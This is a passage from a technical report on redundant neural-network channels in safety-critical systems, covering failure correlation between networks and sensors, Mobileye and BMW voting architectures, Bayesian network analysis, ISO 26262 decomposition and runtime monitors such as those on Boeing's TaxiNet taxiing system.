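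The European Union's AI Act is less demanding on this point. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and says they can achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. It doesn't require the redundant parts to be independent, so a manufacturer could argue that two copies of one network qualify. The requirement does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

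## Several neural networks doing the same task

A manufacturer that wants to back up one neural network with another needs evidence that the two are unlikely to fail together. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and networks may too. In principle, researchers can easily measure this by running both networks on images with known answers and counting how often both are wrong.

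### Failure correlation

The failure correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the events "channel 1 is wrong" and "channel 2 is wrong" on the same input. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two channels are wrong on exactly the same inputs.

Suppose each network is wrong with probability p. The covariance of the two events is P(both wrong) − p². An event with probability p has a variance of p(1−p), and the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

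ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1−p))

Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p at 10⁻⁴, or one wrong output in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| ρ | Both wrong about once in | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000,000 inputs | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 990,000 inputs | 99-fold |
| 0.58 | 17,200 inputs | 1.7-fold |

If two networks are each wrong with probability p = 0.0001, a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between their errors makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence. When one network is wrong, the other is wrong with probability p + ρ(1−p), which is close to ρ if p is much smaller than ρ. In that case, ρ plays the same role as the beta factor does for hardware.

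The formula assumes that the networks are equally accurate. If they aren't, a low ρ can be misleading. Suppose a good network is wrong once in 10,000 images and a poor one once in 100, and the poor one is wrong on every image that the good one gets wrong. The poor network adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.1. An auditor should therefore ask for the count of joint failures as well as the correlation.

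### Pairs of small image classifiers

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures ρ for pairs of networks that classify small images. The images came from two datasets: EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which contains colour photographs of animals and machines in ten categories. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training images, architectures (some had three layers of image filters instead of the usual two) and rules for choosing random starting weights. The researchers tested each of the eight combinations ten times.

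Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Training the networks on separate images lowered it, but it stayed far above zero. The table shows pairs that differed in architecture and starting weights. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | Training images | ρ | One network wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent |
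|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Shared | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST | Separate | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR10 | Shared | 0.74 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Separate | 0.65 | 33.7% | 25.9% | 11.4% |

Shared training data is clearly a coupling factor here, but removing it didn't make the pairs safer. The networks trained on separate images were less accurate, which cancelled the benefit on EMNIST and outweighed it on CIFAR10. It isn't clear why they were less accurate, because Gottschalk and colleagues report that they gave every network only half of the training images so that the pairs that shared data would have no advantage. A developer with a fixed set of images does face a trade-off between separate data and accuracy, though, because splitting the set leaves each network with less to learn from.

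The researchers also checked whether the correlation arose only because some images were harder than others. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group on EMNIST, the correlation for pairs of networks with nothing in common was 0.27, still too high for independence. In the four most confident groups, it was 0.98 or higher, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Those groups would have contained few errors, and some may have been mislabelled images, which count as errors for every network. Even so, the result is a problem for designs that rely on a second network to catch the first one's confident mistakes.

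All these networks were tiny by current standards and were wrong on 9% to 34% of images. A correlation measured at those error rates may not hold at one error in 10,000, so the 0.58 in the first table is only an illustration. The correlation could be lower for a well-trained pair, or higher if the few remaining errors are on images that every network gets wrong.

### Training networks to fail separately

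Gottschalk and colleagues next tried to remove the correlation through training. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. They added a second penalty, so that when one network got an image wrong, the other was penalised for giving that same wrong answer a high probability.

A moderate version of this helped a little on EMNIST. It lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the share of images that at least one network got right by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A much heavier penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A different penalty that targeted the correlation directly made it negative, with a smaller gain in performance. Networks can always fail on different images if they fail often enough, so a low correlation is of little use unless accuracy holds up.

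With five networks, all five were wrong at once on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on only a few letters per million. The heaviest penalty in this trial reduced the accuracy of one of the five networks to 39%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked much better than giving them different training. In 3D-MNIST, each handwritten digit is a three-dimensional cloud of points. The researchers rotated each cloud to five angles and trained one network on a flat picture from each angle. The average correlation fell to 0.24 without the extra penalty, and adding the penalty didn't help further. Individual networks were right on 70% to 82% of digits, and the five together were right on 89%. But all five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. If the correlation were still 0.24 at a failure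 probability of p = 10⁻⁴, a second network would reduce failures about fourfold.

Those five pictures came from a single digital object. Sensors that work on different physical principles might have less correlated errors, and the researchers caution that their figures don't apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanning).

### How much data it takes to show a low correlation

The experiment was a response to how much data it takes to test a car's perception. The researchers estimate that German drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres for every death they cause. To show directly that a car's perception is safer than that by a reasonable margin, a company would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019.

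If two redundant subsystems fail independently, the company can test each to a much weaker standard and multiply their failure rates. This reduces the best-case requirement to about 52 million images. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.01, the best-case requirement is about 37 billion images.

The plan fails because the company would also have to prove that ρ is low, which takes about as many images as testing the pair as a single system. Suppose the target is one joint failure in 100 million images, and each network is wrong once in 10,000. For the multiplication to be roughly right, ρ can't be much above 0.0001. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so getting it down to 0.0001 takes on the order of 1/0.0001², or 100 million, images, and around 300 million at 95% confidence. Testing the pair as a single system would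 also take about 300 million, assuming no joint failures occurred.

The two numbers match because a company can show that the correlation is low only by showing that joint failures are very rare, which requires checking enough images for some to have turned up. A company could avoid this test by arguing from the design that the networks fail independently, but these experiments give little support for that argument when both networks do the same job from the same image.

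### Object detectors in simulated traffic

A vehicle's perception system has to identify and locate several objects in each image, which is harder than naming one letter. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested object detectors on 2,000 images from a drive through a simulated town. They counted an error whenever a detector missed or mislabelled an object, or reported one that wasn't there.

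One proposed score, "coverage", is the share of items on which at least one detector is right, where an item is a real object or a false detection. Coverage was 0.806 for one detector, 0.904 for two different ones and 0.956 for five, so all five were wrong on about 4% of items.

The results depended heavily on which networks were paired. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one detector family, were both wrong on 14.5% of items, and at least one was wrong on 23.2%, so they shared about 63% of their combined errors. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, shared about 22%. Switching to a different kind of detector is a much larger change than adding one layer to a small network, so this result need not contradict the finding that architecture hardly matters. Pairing different designs did not guarantee high coverage, since SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest of all 21 pairs, at 0.842.

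Coverage overstates the benefit of redundancy because it is calculated as if the car knew which detector was right. It can also rise when engineers add a detector that produces many false alarms, because those alarms add items without adding shared errors.

Voting removes the first assumption, but also most of the gain. The standard accuracy score for detectors, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588. A vote of four detectors, which kept any object that at least two of them reported, scored 0.609, and a vote of five scored 0.559. As with the coding agents, voting barely improved on the best member, and adding another member could make the result worse.

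This evidence is the most relevant here to vehicles, because companies could use detectors of this kind in them. But it comes from a single simulated town, and the detectors' error rates were far higher than would be acceptable for a safety function.

An auditor could make the same comparison on real images. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) point out in *Differences in Detection* that standard scores rate each detector on its own, so they don't show whether two detectors miss the same objects. Their software sorts the real objects in a dataset into four groups: found by both detectors, found only by the first, found only by the second, and missed by both. A redundancy audit needs the fourth group. In their trial on everyday photographs, the lower-scoring detector found some objects that the higher-scoring one missed. The method doesn't cover false alarms, so an auditor would have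 to count shared ones separately.

### Shared pretrained models and language models

Developers often start from a pretrained model, which another company has trained on a large general dataset, and train it further for their own task. Two suppliers can therefore deliver networks that look unrelated but were built from the same pretrained model.

This coupling factor is easiest to see in language models because so many of them have answered the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The figure was 97% for one of Meta's Llama models and another model based on a closely related one.

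Models that shared a developer or base architecture agreed more on their errors, but models from separate suppliers could also agree closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. If this also holds for vision networks, improving both channels will make failures rarer, but a larger share of them will be common to both.

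The same problem appears with other kinds of question:

- *Legal questions.* *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.
- *Rough numerical estimates.* *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts the correlation of errors between 15 small models at 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. Averaging all 15 models left their systematic error unchanged on one of four question sets. With independent errors, it would have shrunk almost fourfold.
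- *Forecasts.* In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every cautious forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these figures can be used directly as ρ in the formula for P(both wrong). Some measure whether models choose the same wrong answer and others measure errors in numerical outputs, while ρ measures whether two channels are wrong at the same time. The tasks are also very different from physical control. The figures are most relevant to a robot that uses one language model to plan its actions and another to check the plan, where the danger is that both models agree on a wrong answer.

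It may be possible to choose less similar models before collecting any failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much more a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately, which indicates how many patterns of text they share. They then gave the 38 models ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess but did not remove it. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not help in choosing pairs.

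A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and developers can build one on a pretrained model that handles images and text. If two policies are built on the same pretrained model and its training images contained few transparent objects, both may reach for a glass in the wrong place. A robot's movements also change what its camera records next, so one shared mistake can lead to others, an effect that correlations from still images don't capture.

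*FailBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on a related task, judging whether a robot has completed its job. Most pairs of models were wrong on largely different samples. The exception was a pair that shared 82% of their combined errors because both answered "failure" almost regardless of the input. Combining the three strongest models raised the score only from 0.76, for the best one alone, to 0.78, and the combination scored just 0.55 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. *FailBench* describes one pair's overlap of 0.28 as promising, but if the two models are wrong equally often, each is wrong on about 44% of the samples that the other gets wrong, which would be a very poor beta factor for redundant hardware.

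Retraining a network after an audit can change which failures it shares with other networks. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) retrained a network that separates normal computter traffic from attacks. Accuracy on about 170,000 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the network now misclassified 784 cases that it had previously classified correctly. These made up nearly half of the roughly 1,700 remaining errors. If a camera network correctly handled cases that a lidar channel got wrong, retraining could make the camera network fail on those cases too, even as its average accuracy improved. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but their result is a good reason to recount joint failures after every retraining.

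### The same miss, frame after frame

A camera's many pictures of a scene provide redundancy over time, but counting each one as another chance to notice an object depends on the same assumption of independence. Errors tend to come in runs from one picture to the next, as on the shuttle bus.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching another that has stopped. The tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, drops the stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the car in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in a given run of 14 frames is 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the overall miss rate is still 5% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9¹³,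 or about 1.3%. A test that reports only the miss rate per frame would give both detectors the same result, even though one is far more likely to cause a crash.

Assuming independence can also make the tracker itself less safe. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that a lidar-based detector missed three times in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, the tracker put the probability that the car was there at 0.999. That probability drops to 0.11 if the tracker treats the misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, but only to 0.875 if it allows for misses that persist.

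On recorded drives with 281 vehicles, allowing for persistent misses improved tracking accuracy only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent false alarms helped far more, raising the strong detector's score from 81.4 to 86.6. But an average over many vehicles is of little use for assessing the rare long run of misses that causes a crash.

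Requiring several frames to agree filters out brief errors. Bloomfield and colleagues also tested an automated golf cart that sometimes braked for an object at a safe distance, and they proposed that it brake only after several consecutive signals. In the same tests, they put a panel printed with a picture of a car in front of the cart. The detector often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. More frames of the same panel would probably have produced the same label.

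Movement helps because it changes the view. When Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many test images a car would need, they assumed that images less than a metre apart were probably correlated and that little of the correlation was left after ten metres. The shuttle bus moves 75 centimetres between images at full speed, so by that estimate the 20 images it takes in a second are worth between 1.5 and 15 independent images. When the bus is standing still at a crossing, they are worth hardly more than one.

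### Where ensembles still help

An ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined into one, can be useful even if its members aren't independent. In the 3D-MNIST experiment, combining five views reduced the error rate from about 25% for an average network to 11%, even with a correlation of 0.24 between networks. If a developer wants better perception and makes no claim about redundancy, such a gain may well be worth the extra computing.

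Disagreement within an ensemble also helps detect errors, because at least one member must be wrong. For the EMNIST pairs with separate training images, the second network was right on about 38% of the images that the first got wrong. A machine that stopped whenever the two disagreed would catch at least those errors. Its designer could count the detected disagreements towards diagnostic coverage, but only at the measured rate. The other 62% of errors would need a different check, especially because the networks shared almost all of their confident errors in that experiment.

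## Separate camera and radar-lidar channels in automated cars

Giving neural networks different views of the same object reduced their shared errors, and a car can make its channels differ even more by using sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera records light, so it captures colour and texture but has to infer distance. A radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and a lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Glare that obscures a camera's image does not affect a radar. These physical differences are the strongest case for independence between learned channels, and Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has based a safety argument on them.

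### Mobileye's argument

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye first estimate how much driving it would take to prove a car safe. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than American drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours. That would mean one per billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, which is what 3.3 million cars drive in a year. Even then, a car that averages one failure per billion hours would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure.

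In one proposed design, engineers independently develop three subsystems that use different technologies. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. A ghost can cause a crash if it makes the car brake hard at speed with another car close behind.

The researchers don't assume full independence. They require that for any two subsystems and either kind of mistake,

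P(both wrong) ≤ c × P(subsystem 1 wrong) × P(subsystem 2 wrong)

Joint mistakes are no more frequent than under independence if c is 1, but can be ten times as frequent if c is 10.

The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three pairs misses together with probability at most cp², so the total is at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour with c close to 1, each subsystem can fail about once in 100,000 hours. A company can check that rate separately for each subsystem, using recorded drives.

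### How much independence the bound needs

The amount of testing needed depends on c, but the paper gives no value for it. The table shows how long each subsystem would have to run without a mistake to meet the 10⁻⁹ target with 95% confidence. The last column converts c into the failure correlation ρ.

| c | Allowed mistakes of each kind, per hour | Hours without a mistake, per subsystem | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
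| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 million | 0.0004 |
| 600,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million | 0.01 |

The test hours grow only with the square root of c, so the method still saves a great deal of testing when joint mistakes are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if the channels erred independently. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) also models a majority vote between sensors, and concludes that testing on real roads is feasible if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

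"Weakly" is a strict condition, though. Even a correlation of 0.01, far below the 0.24 between the networks with different views, raises the amount of testing needed almost 800-fold.

As with two networks on one camera, the company can't confirm c by testing, because showing that joint mistakes are rare enough would take even more driving than testing the whole car. The company has to base its argument for independence on the design instead.

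Berk and colleagues also caution that hours of test driving are not all equivalent. Low sun or a gust of rain causes a run of errors lasting a few seconds, while weather changes the error rate for hours. A subsystem could pass 230,000 hours of testing in mostly clear weather and still perform poorly in fog.

They also warn against reading 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the sensor is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate sensors meet the target, and the test passes half of those and 5% of the other 80. Ten safe sensors and four unsafe ones pass, so about 29% of those that pass are unsafe.

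Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the independence of the two channels by comparing how their sensors fail. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which rarely affect cameras. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect nonexistent ones because of reflections from droplets. They also expect the car to have to slow down when its sensors are affected, which would make unnecessary braking less dangerous.

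This is plausible, but it doesn't show that c is small. Fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian from a camera can also weaken the lidar's echo, in which case both sensors miss the pedestrian.

### A car that drives on cameras alone

Mobileye later reduced the three subsystems to two channels. Its web page *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines both channels. Each channel has to detect everything relevant and build its own complete model of the surroundings. In the more common design, software merges the data from all sensors into one model, so there is no second model to compare it with.

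On another page about its safety methodology, Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities, which amounts to setting c to 1. Weast (2020) makes the same assumption in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, reasoning that two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours will fail together once in 10⁸ hours.

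Even if the channels are independent, that result depends on the unit of time. Doing the same calculation per minute gives one joint failure in 6 billion hours, a rate 60 times lower. To choose between the two figures, an analyst needs to know how long a failure lasts.

When two channels disagree, there is no majority. Even with three channels, voting is best suited to yes-or-no questions. If the three put the edge of the lane in three different places, there may still be no majority.

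Mobileye's 2024 safety architecture addresses this by giving its three parts different jobs. A primary system proposes an output, a guardian checks it, and a fallback supplies the output if the guardian rejects the primary's. Like a 2oo3 vote, the scheme tolerates any single failure, because a wrong output gets through only if two parts fail. Either the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its output, or the guardian rejects the primary's output, which means one of them was wrong, and the fallback is wrong too. A cause that affects both the primary and the guardian would defeat the scheme.

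*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, November 2024) announced a new safety paper with two requirements. The car must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and the company must eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is much easier to meet than the thousandfold improvement in the 2017 paper. By March 2025, BMW had a similar architecture in customers' cars.

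### BMW's vote between three sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The paper's examples use numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism.

In one example, a car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the way. An automated car encounters this about once in 50 hours of driving, and the engineers want such encounters to cause no more than one death per billion hours. The system can therefore fail in at most one of 20 million encounters, a rate far too low to measure by direct testing.

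The proposed design has a camera channel, a radar channel and a lidar channel. Each tracks nearby objects and sends an emergency braking request if something in the lane is closer than the safe distance. The car brakes if at least two channels send a request. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, so the two-channel rule matters only when the comfort channel doesn't react enough. In the real car, the system switches to a safe fallback path if at least two sensor channels detect a violation of their safety limits.

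Another example shows how much the vote reduces the testing needed. The three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively. The engineers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so that a sensor with no failures isn't assigned a failure probability of zero. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails for about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

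The result depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose all three miss one pedestrian in 10,000 for a shared reason. The vote then fails for about 11 pedestrians in 100,000, ten times the estimate. A test with 1,000 pedestrians has a 90% chance of including none of these cases.

Werling and colleagues give a realistic example of such a dependence. Radar and lidar software both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. If both miss a stopped car, they outvote the camera that detected it. Mobileye's design puts radar and lidar in the same channel, so this weakness can disable only one of its two channels.

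### Missed dangers and false braking

The voting rule determines whether missed dangers or false alarms are more common. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses one danger in 1,000 and raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

| Rule for braking | Missed dangers, per million | Missed dangers if the sensors also share one miss in 10,000 | False braking, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
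| Any one sensor (1oo3) | 0.001 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Any two sensors (2oo3) | 3 | 103 | 3 |
| All three sensors (3oo3) | 3,000 | 3,100 | 0.001 |

If the sensors miss obstacles independently, letting any one of the three brake the car (1oo3) instead of requiring two to agree (2oo3) makes misses 3,000 times rarer but false braking 1,000 times as common. If the sensors share misses, false braking increases just as much, but misses fall by only 3%. The case for letting one sensor brake the car therefore weakens as the sensors' misses overlap more.

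The two columns also have different units, because the blocked lane comes up once in 50 hours while a false alarm can occur at any moment of the drive. Werling and colleagues note that making the car react more readily in one dangerous scenario can increase the risk of false braking on every journey. Weast considers false braking only uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but a safety argument can't assume they all will.

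### Jobs that only one sensor can do

A car with cameras, radar and lidar may have redundant sensing for some of the driving task but depend on a single kind of sensor for the rest. Radar and lidar don't measure the colour of a traffic light, so neither can catch the error if the camera network reads red as green. Mobileye calls such sensors "complementary, not redundant".

Redundancy can also depend on distance. If the camera, radar and lidar detect a stopped car at 90, 60 and 40 metres respectively, a two-out-of-three vote can't trigger braking until 60 metres, because only the camera has detected the car before then.

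An auditor should count channels separately for each function and range. A table that lists "radar and lidar" as compensation for "camera fails" would be wrong for traffic lights, because neither sensor can read their color. Each row should name the function, such as "camera misreads the traffic light". The compensation column for that row would be empty unless the designers had provided something else, such as a signal sent by radio.

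### What separate sensors still share

Different physics removes only some of the coupling factors. An auditor of a car with camera and radar-lidar channels could start with this list.

| Shared factor | How it could affect both channels |
|---|---|
| Weather | Dense fog weakens both the camera image and the lidar echoes. |
| Occlusion | A parked van hides a child from the camera and the lidar. |
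| Rare objects | Neither training set contains an overturned lorry. |
| Labels | People label the lidar data by looking at the camera images, so they leave the same objects out of both training sets. |
| Map | An outdated map makes both channels place a car in the wrong lane. |
| Clock | A timing error makes both channels report a moving car where it was a moment ago. |
| Mounting | A knock to the roof frame tilts all the sensors on it. |
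| Planner | Both channels detect the obstacle, but the one planner makes a bad decision. |

Some of these couplings appear in the published designs. Mobileye's 2017 camera system uses a map to convert objects in a flat image into positions on the road. BMW's simplified design estimates the lane from the camera and a map with satellite positioning. If that estimate puts an obstacle outside the car's lane, the car may not brake even when the lidar has located the obstacle accurately. Werling and colleagues omit errors in the lane estimate and the car's own speed from their example.

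Designers can remove other couplings. In the BMW example, the engineers train the three channels on separately collected data and check the training software for errors that could affect all of them. The example product also doesn't operate in rain or at roadworks, which makes it less useful but means the engineers don't have to prove that the sensors fail independently in those conditions.

None of these works reports how often cameras, lidar and radar make mistakes together on real roads. Mobileye's case for independence rests on physical reasoning, BMW's numbers are illustrative, and Berk and colleagues use a synthetic case study.

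A company with recorded drives could collect the camera's dangerous misses and check what the lidar detected each time. If the company found 100 such misses and the lidar was right every time, it could conclude only that the lidar shares fewer than about 3% of the camera's dangerous misses. For c to be as low as 1,000, that share would have to be about 0.04%. The check would be good at exposing a strong dependence but far too weak to confirm the independence that the argument needs.

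### Bayesian networks

A fault tree works best when each event either happens or doesn't and the basic events are independent. A Bayesian network is more flexible because a variable can take many values and one cause can affect several channels. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, usually from cause to effect, and each variable has a table or formula for its probability given its causes.

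In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) use invented data to model one perception system as both a fault tree and a Bayesian network. Sensor 1 performs poorly when objects are small or partly hidden, and sensor 2 when traffic is heavy or objects are distant. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. The Bayesian network adds an arrow from traffic to occlusion, because heavy traffic hides objects from sensor 1 and also makes detection harder for sensor 2.

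In the published probabilities, sensor 2's miss rate rises from 0.3% in light traffic to 2.5% in heavy traffic, while sensor 1's rises only from 1.4% to 1.6%. Over all traffic conditions, both sensors miss an object 1.93 times in 10,000, compared with 1.83 if they were independent, so the shared effect of traffic adds only 6%. If sensor 1 were as sensitive to traffic as sensor 2, joint misses would be about 70% more frequent than if the sensors were independent. An auditor who finds a shared cause should therefore estimate its effect on each channel before deciding how serious it is.

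An analyst can also use the network to distinguish a correlation from the effect of a design change. In the example, the system misses unhidden objects 2.5 times less often than it misses objects on average. Removing occlusion alone, for instance by mounting a sensor high enough to see over other cars, would reduce misses only 2.0-fold. The difference arises because unhidden objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic, both of which make them easier to detect.

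BMW uses Bayesian networks partly to distinguish late detections from complete misses. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h. A fault tree with only the states "detected" and "missed" would count this collision as either a success or a full-speed crash.

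Werling and colleagues put the detection distances into a network for the blocked-lane example and simulated 100,000 encounters. The simulated system caused about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the example's figure for human drivers in all scenarios combined. The main cause was the car's speed, because at higher speeds all three sensors tended to detect the obstacle later and the car needed more distance to stop.

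The sensor software also waited for several consistent readings before it reacted. Shortening that delay would have increased false braking, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the next lane. This reduced the risk without requiring the sensors to be more independent.

### Splitting a safety requirement between channels

ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer meet a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, with two redundant elements that are each developed to the less demanding ASIL B. The standard calls this decomposition. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original requirement by itself.

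Werling and colleagues conclude that their perception channels don't qualify. A camera channel that occasionally misses a stopped car doesn't satisfy "avoid a collision" by itself, and neither does the radar or lidar channel. BMW therefore kept every channel at the original level, even though the vote prevents a fault in any one of them from controlling the car. By the same reading, Mobileye's channels wouldn't qualify either, because although each can drive a car alone, a channel that fails once in 10,000 hours needs the other to reach the target.

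Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard. They suggest that a revised version could let manufacturers calculate how software faults and perception errors combine, once the industry agrees on the assumptions. The most important assumption would be how often the channels fail together. Until someone measures that on the road, there is a good case for keeping the strict rule, because relaxing it would give manufacturers credit for independence they haven't demonstrated.

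## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A second channel that can drive a whole car is expensive, and its designers still have to show that it won't fail together with the first. Many designs use a simpler arrangement, in which a runtime monitor runs beside a component and checks its inputs or outputs during operation, and a backup controller takes over if the monitor raises an alarm. The backup only has to make the machine safe, but the alarm has to come early enough for it to do so.

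### An aircraft steered along a runway by a camera

Boeing built an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft with a neural network called TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing looks forward. From each image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its heading and the line (the heading error). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). For a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres a second, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the steering rule as

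steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

This rule brings both estimates to zero, whether or not they are right. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 4 metres too far to the right. The aircraft then settles 4 metres to the left of the centreline, pointing straight ahead, while the network's estimate of its position is zero. This happens without any fault in the loop, and the error can't be detected from inside it.

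Collins Aerospace led a team that added monitors to Boeing's platform, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, describes four of them:

- *GPS.* This monitor adds up GPS velocity readings to estimate the cross-track error. The system prefers it when GPS is working well.
- *Conventional vision.* This one finds the centreline with edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also resets the GPS position.
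- *Inertial.* If both of the others are unavailable, this monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the last good estimate.
- *Confidence.* This monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping.

The resets matter because small errors accumulate. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 metres a second uses up Boeing's 1.5-metre allowance in 15 seconds.

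The software continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence and issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The command depends on both where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on a runway. No second controller takes over the steering, so slowing and stopping are the only backup.

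To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. Training a network badly is a good way to inject a fault when the hardware works, and engineers could do the same on the shuttle bus. But Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, missed alarms or false alarms, so the demonstrations show that the monitors can work but not how often.

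### The simplex architecture

The taxiing design is a version of the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered as a way to use complex software without having to trust it. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can verify it completely.
2. A simple controller does the job badly or only stops the machine, but engineers can verify it. They also work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.
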